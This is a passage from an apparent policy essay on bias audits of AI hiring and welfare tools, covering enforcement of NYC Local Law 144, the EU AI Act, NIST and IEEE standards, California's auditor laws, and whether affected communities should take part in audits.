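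An employer whose tool produced a low ratio would have a good reason to decide that the law did not apply, because the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found were above 0.80. This may be because employers with low ratios didn't publish them, or because most of the tools met the threshold. The published audits aren't enough to tell which, because nobody knows what the unpublished ones would show. A fifth of the ratios also had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

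Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total, from 44 reports. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The city kept no central collection, so a team of six people spent hundreds of hours searching. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

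Many audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants. The rules require auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but not to estimate how much including them might change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. That ratio leaves out another 100 people who did not state their sex, 30 of whom the tool selected.

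| Who the other 100 might be | Men selected | Women selected | Lower ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 (women) |
| 50 men (25 selected), 50 women (5 selected) | 75 of 150 | 50 of 150 | 0.67 (women) |
| 50 men (5 selected), 50 women (25 selected) | 55 of 150 | 70 of 150 | 0.79 (men) |

The tool might disadvantage women, men or neither. Gerchick and colleagues found that once they allowed for missing data, the tools in the published audits could often be violating the four-fifths rule. An auditor could easily add the range of possible ratios to the report, and the city could require it. To find out why applicants leave the question blank, an auditor would need some knowledge of what they fear will happen if they answer.

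### How the city enforced it

The city gave enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In June 2025, its commissioner told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to fill that gap (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the department had received few complaints.

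The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the department's work in December 2025. The department had received few complaints partly because they weren't getting through. The Comptroller's staff called the city's information line as if to complain about a hiring tool, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

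The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but when the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the auditor's independence, the data and methods, the quality of the audit or its publication. The department hadn't followed its own procedures for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so neither count shows how many employers needed an audit and published nothing.

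The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain, to search for violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect tougher enforcement. But DLA Piper gives the same figures for the 32 companies and also reports that the department accepted most of the recommendations.

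Sam Levine became the department's new commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money, staff and technical capacity. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More inspectors could find missing or defective audits, but an employer could still pass the inspection with a tool that ranks women below men near the top of the list.

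Other states impose different duties. Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about a tool and the data it uses but doesn't require them to audit it, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). If someone sues, evidence that the employer tested for bias may count in its favour. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. It also specifically bans using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups. This second ban builds sociocultural knowledge into the law, because zip codes can reveal race only where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, as Americans often do. An inspector can check whether a tool uses zip codes without knowing this.

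### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Under Article 10, developers have to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. They must also use data that reflect, as far as the system's purpose requires, the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. A company that sells an American résumé screener in Spain would have to consider, for example, that Spanish applicants usually have two surnames and often attach a photograph.

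This comes closer than anything in Local Law 144 to requiring sociocultural knowledge. But the duty is about data, and the article doesn't require anyone who knows the setting to review that data. A developer might satisfy the duty with population statistics. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, the developer also assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to ask who judged that the data suited Spain.

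Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must identify which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them and what to do if it does. A city screening welfare applications, as Amsterdam did, would need such an assessment. A private company buying a hiring tool normally would not need one, but it would have to tell workers and their representatives before using the tool on them.

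The Act addresses consultation in its preamble, which creates no duties. Recital 96 says that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders" in the assessment, including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required all but small and medium-sized organisations to involve such representatives as far as possible and allow six weeks for replies.

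European data protection law already has a similar duty, but organisations can easily avoid it. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", and it initially decides for itself when that is.

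### Voluntary standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is more explicit about whom to involve. It recommends that the people who define a system's context "reflect demographic diversity" and have broad expertise in the subject and in users' experience. For assessments, it recommends consulting outside experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high risk tolerance could consult nobody and still say it follows the framework.

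In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Removing them would threaten the recommendation about who defines the context more than the one about consultation, which doesn't mention diversity.

IEEE 7003, an engineering association's standard on algorithmic bias, is also voluntary. Developers who use it keep a "bias profile", a running record of their decisions about bias from the first design onwards. They identify early on who will influence the system and whom it will affect. An auditor can later use the profile to check whether the developer considered a particular group, which is hard to tell from the finished system. But a developer can list a group as affected without speaking to any of its members.

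Voluntary standards can acquire legal force when a law refers to them. California has just passed such a law.

### California's rules for auditors

Under AB 1405, anyone who audits whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law will have to register with the state from 2029. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. When they register, they must name the standards they apply, and the law gives NIST's as an example. If auditors adopted the NIST framework's recommendation to consult affected communities, a voluntary practice could become part of a regulated audit.

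The audit team must have the skills the job needs, "including any specialized expertise necessary for the subject matter". For an audit of how a chatbot describes Dalits, that arguably means including someone who knows about caste. But the law doesn't specify this, and the auditor decides who is competent unless the state investigates. The law also doesn't require auditors to speak to the people a system affects. Auditors must describe the limits of their work in their report, and that section would be a good place to disclose that they didn't consult these people. They must give the report to the company they audited, but the law doesn't require them to make it public.

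SB 813 requires the state to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the criteria must cover whether these organizations have staff with "sufficient technical expertise". The law has no equivalent requirement for social expertise. The working groups that advise on the criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state consults others, including consumer, labour and civil society groups, "as appropriate".

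No company has to hire one of these organisations. SB 813 mainly concerns general AI safety, so its omission of sociocultural knowledge is less surprising than it would be in a law on discrimination. The state could still add such knowledge to its criteria, and the consultation is the obvious time to ask for it.

### Auditors from civil society

Organisations that already have sociocultural knowledge could also do the auditing. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini proposed that audits directly involve the people most likely to be harmed, and that auditors be evaluated and accredited. An accrediting body could, for example, ask a firm what it knows about disability before letting it audit a benefits system.

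Civil society groups have already done some of this work without official powers. The city and the Comptroller reviewed 32 companies drawn from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. Two of the six members of Gerchick's team also work for the ACLU. Outsiders found many of the audits, compared them and explained their faults, while the department responsible for the law published no list of its own.

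Such groups usually lack access to the systems. The AI Act gives some access to public authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. They can obtain documents about a high-risk system and, if those are not enough, request technical tests. An equality body that handles complaints from Roma job seekers may know which signs of identity to test, and could request those tests. Campaign groups don't have the same right, but they can complain to the authorities.

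California's SB 813 explicitly allows non-profit organisations to be auditors. But AB 1405 bars auditors with a financial, business, employment "or other interest" that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. This clause is most obviously aimed at auditors who want the company's business, but a company might also use it against a disability group that has campaigned for the company to withdraw its software. Such a group might report only the worst cases. But firms that hope to be hired again next year have a reason to leave those cases out, and under the law, reasonable payment for an audit is not by itself a conflict. One solution is for the group to choose some of the tests and interpret the answers while another auditor draws the sample and does the counting.

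### Checkable duties or mandatory participation

The Comptroller could contradict the city because the law's requirements are narrow. Both teams reviewed the same companies, and anyone can check whether an audit is missing from a website or leaves out a required ratio. If the law had required employers to "meaningfully involve affected communities", the teams could have kept disagreeing about what counts as meaningful. Narrow duties also suit a regulator that admits it is not an expert on discrimination, and small employers that can't afford a series of workshops.

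The drawback is that employers may do only what the law requires. When Local Law 144 took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". The audits don't prove this, but an employer with a good impact ratio can let applicants believe that they do. Such an audit may be worse than none if it stops people from investigating further.

A duty to involve people can lead to participation-washing as easily as to real involvement. A company could sign a contract for a system, then hold one meeting with a friendly charity and file the minutes, and its paperwork would satisfy a regulator.

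Even when participation influences the rules, it doesn't always favour those at risk. New York City received public comments on its draft rules from employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), the comments led to several changes, including a requirement that auditors report how many people they left out because their race or sex was unknown, and an exemption for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Employers and developers can pay lawyers to write comments, but rejected applicants probably never hear about the request for them.

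Lawmakers could make participation easier to check. For instance, they could require a company to consult the affected people before it signs a contract, publish their objections, answer each one in writing and run at least one test that those people choose. An inspector could check the dates, the answers and the test without deciding who was right about the system. US federal agencies already have a similar duty to respond to significant public comments when they make regulations, and courts can strike down a regulation if they don't.

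Companies would probably learn to write bland answers. A test chosen by the people invited is harder to fake because others can examine its result. Older applicants could ask for rates by age, which Local Law 144 doesn't require, or warehouse workers could ask for separate figures for their own jobs. A company that controls the invitations could still find people who will choose an easy test, so an equality body or a trade union should decide whom to invite.

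Lawmakers also have to decide which company is responsible for the audit. A shop with 20 staff can't organise an audit of software it rents, but the vendor could do it once for all its customers. *Null Compliance* explains that New York City made employers responsible because the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. States and the EU have wider reach, and the EU's AI Act already places most of its duties on developers.

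The case for requiring participation is strongest where people can't avoid the system. A job seeker who distrusts an employer's software can apply elsewhere, at least until most employers buy the same product, but someone who needs welfare has only one office to go to. Article 27 applies mainly to public services, so a binding duty to consult would fit naturally there. The Parliament's 2023 draft contains possible wording.
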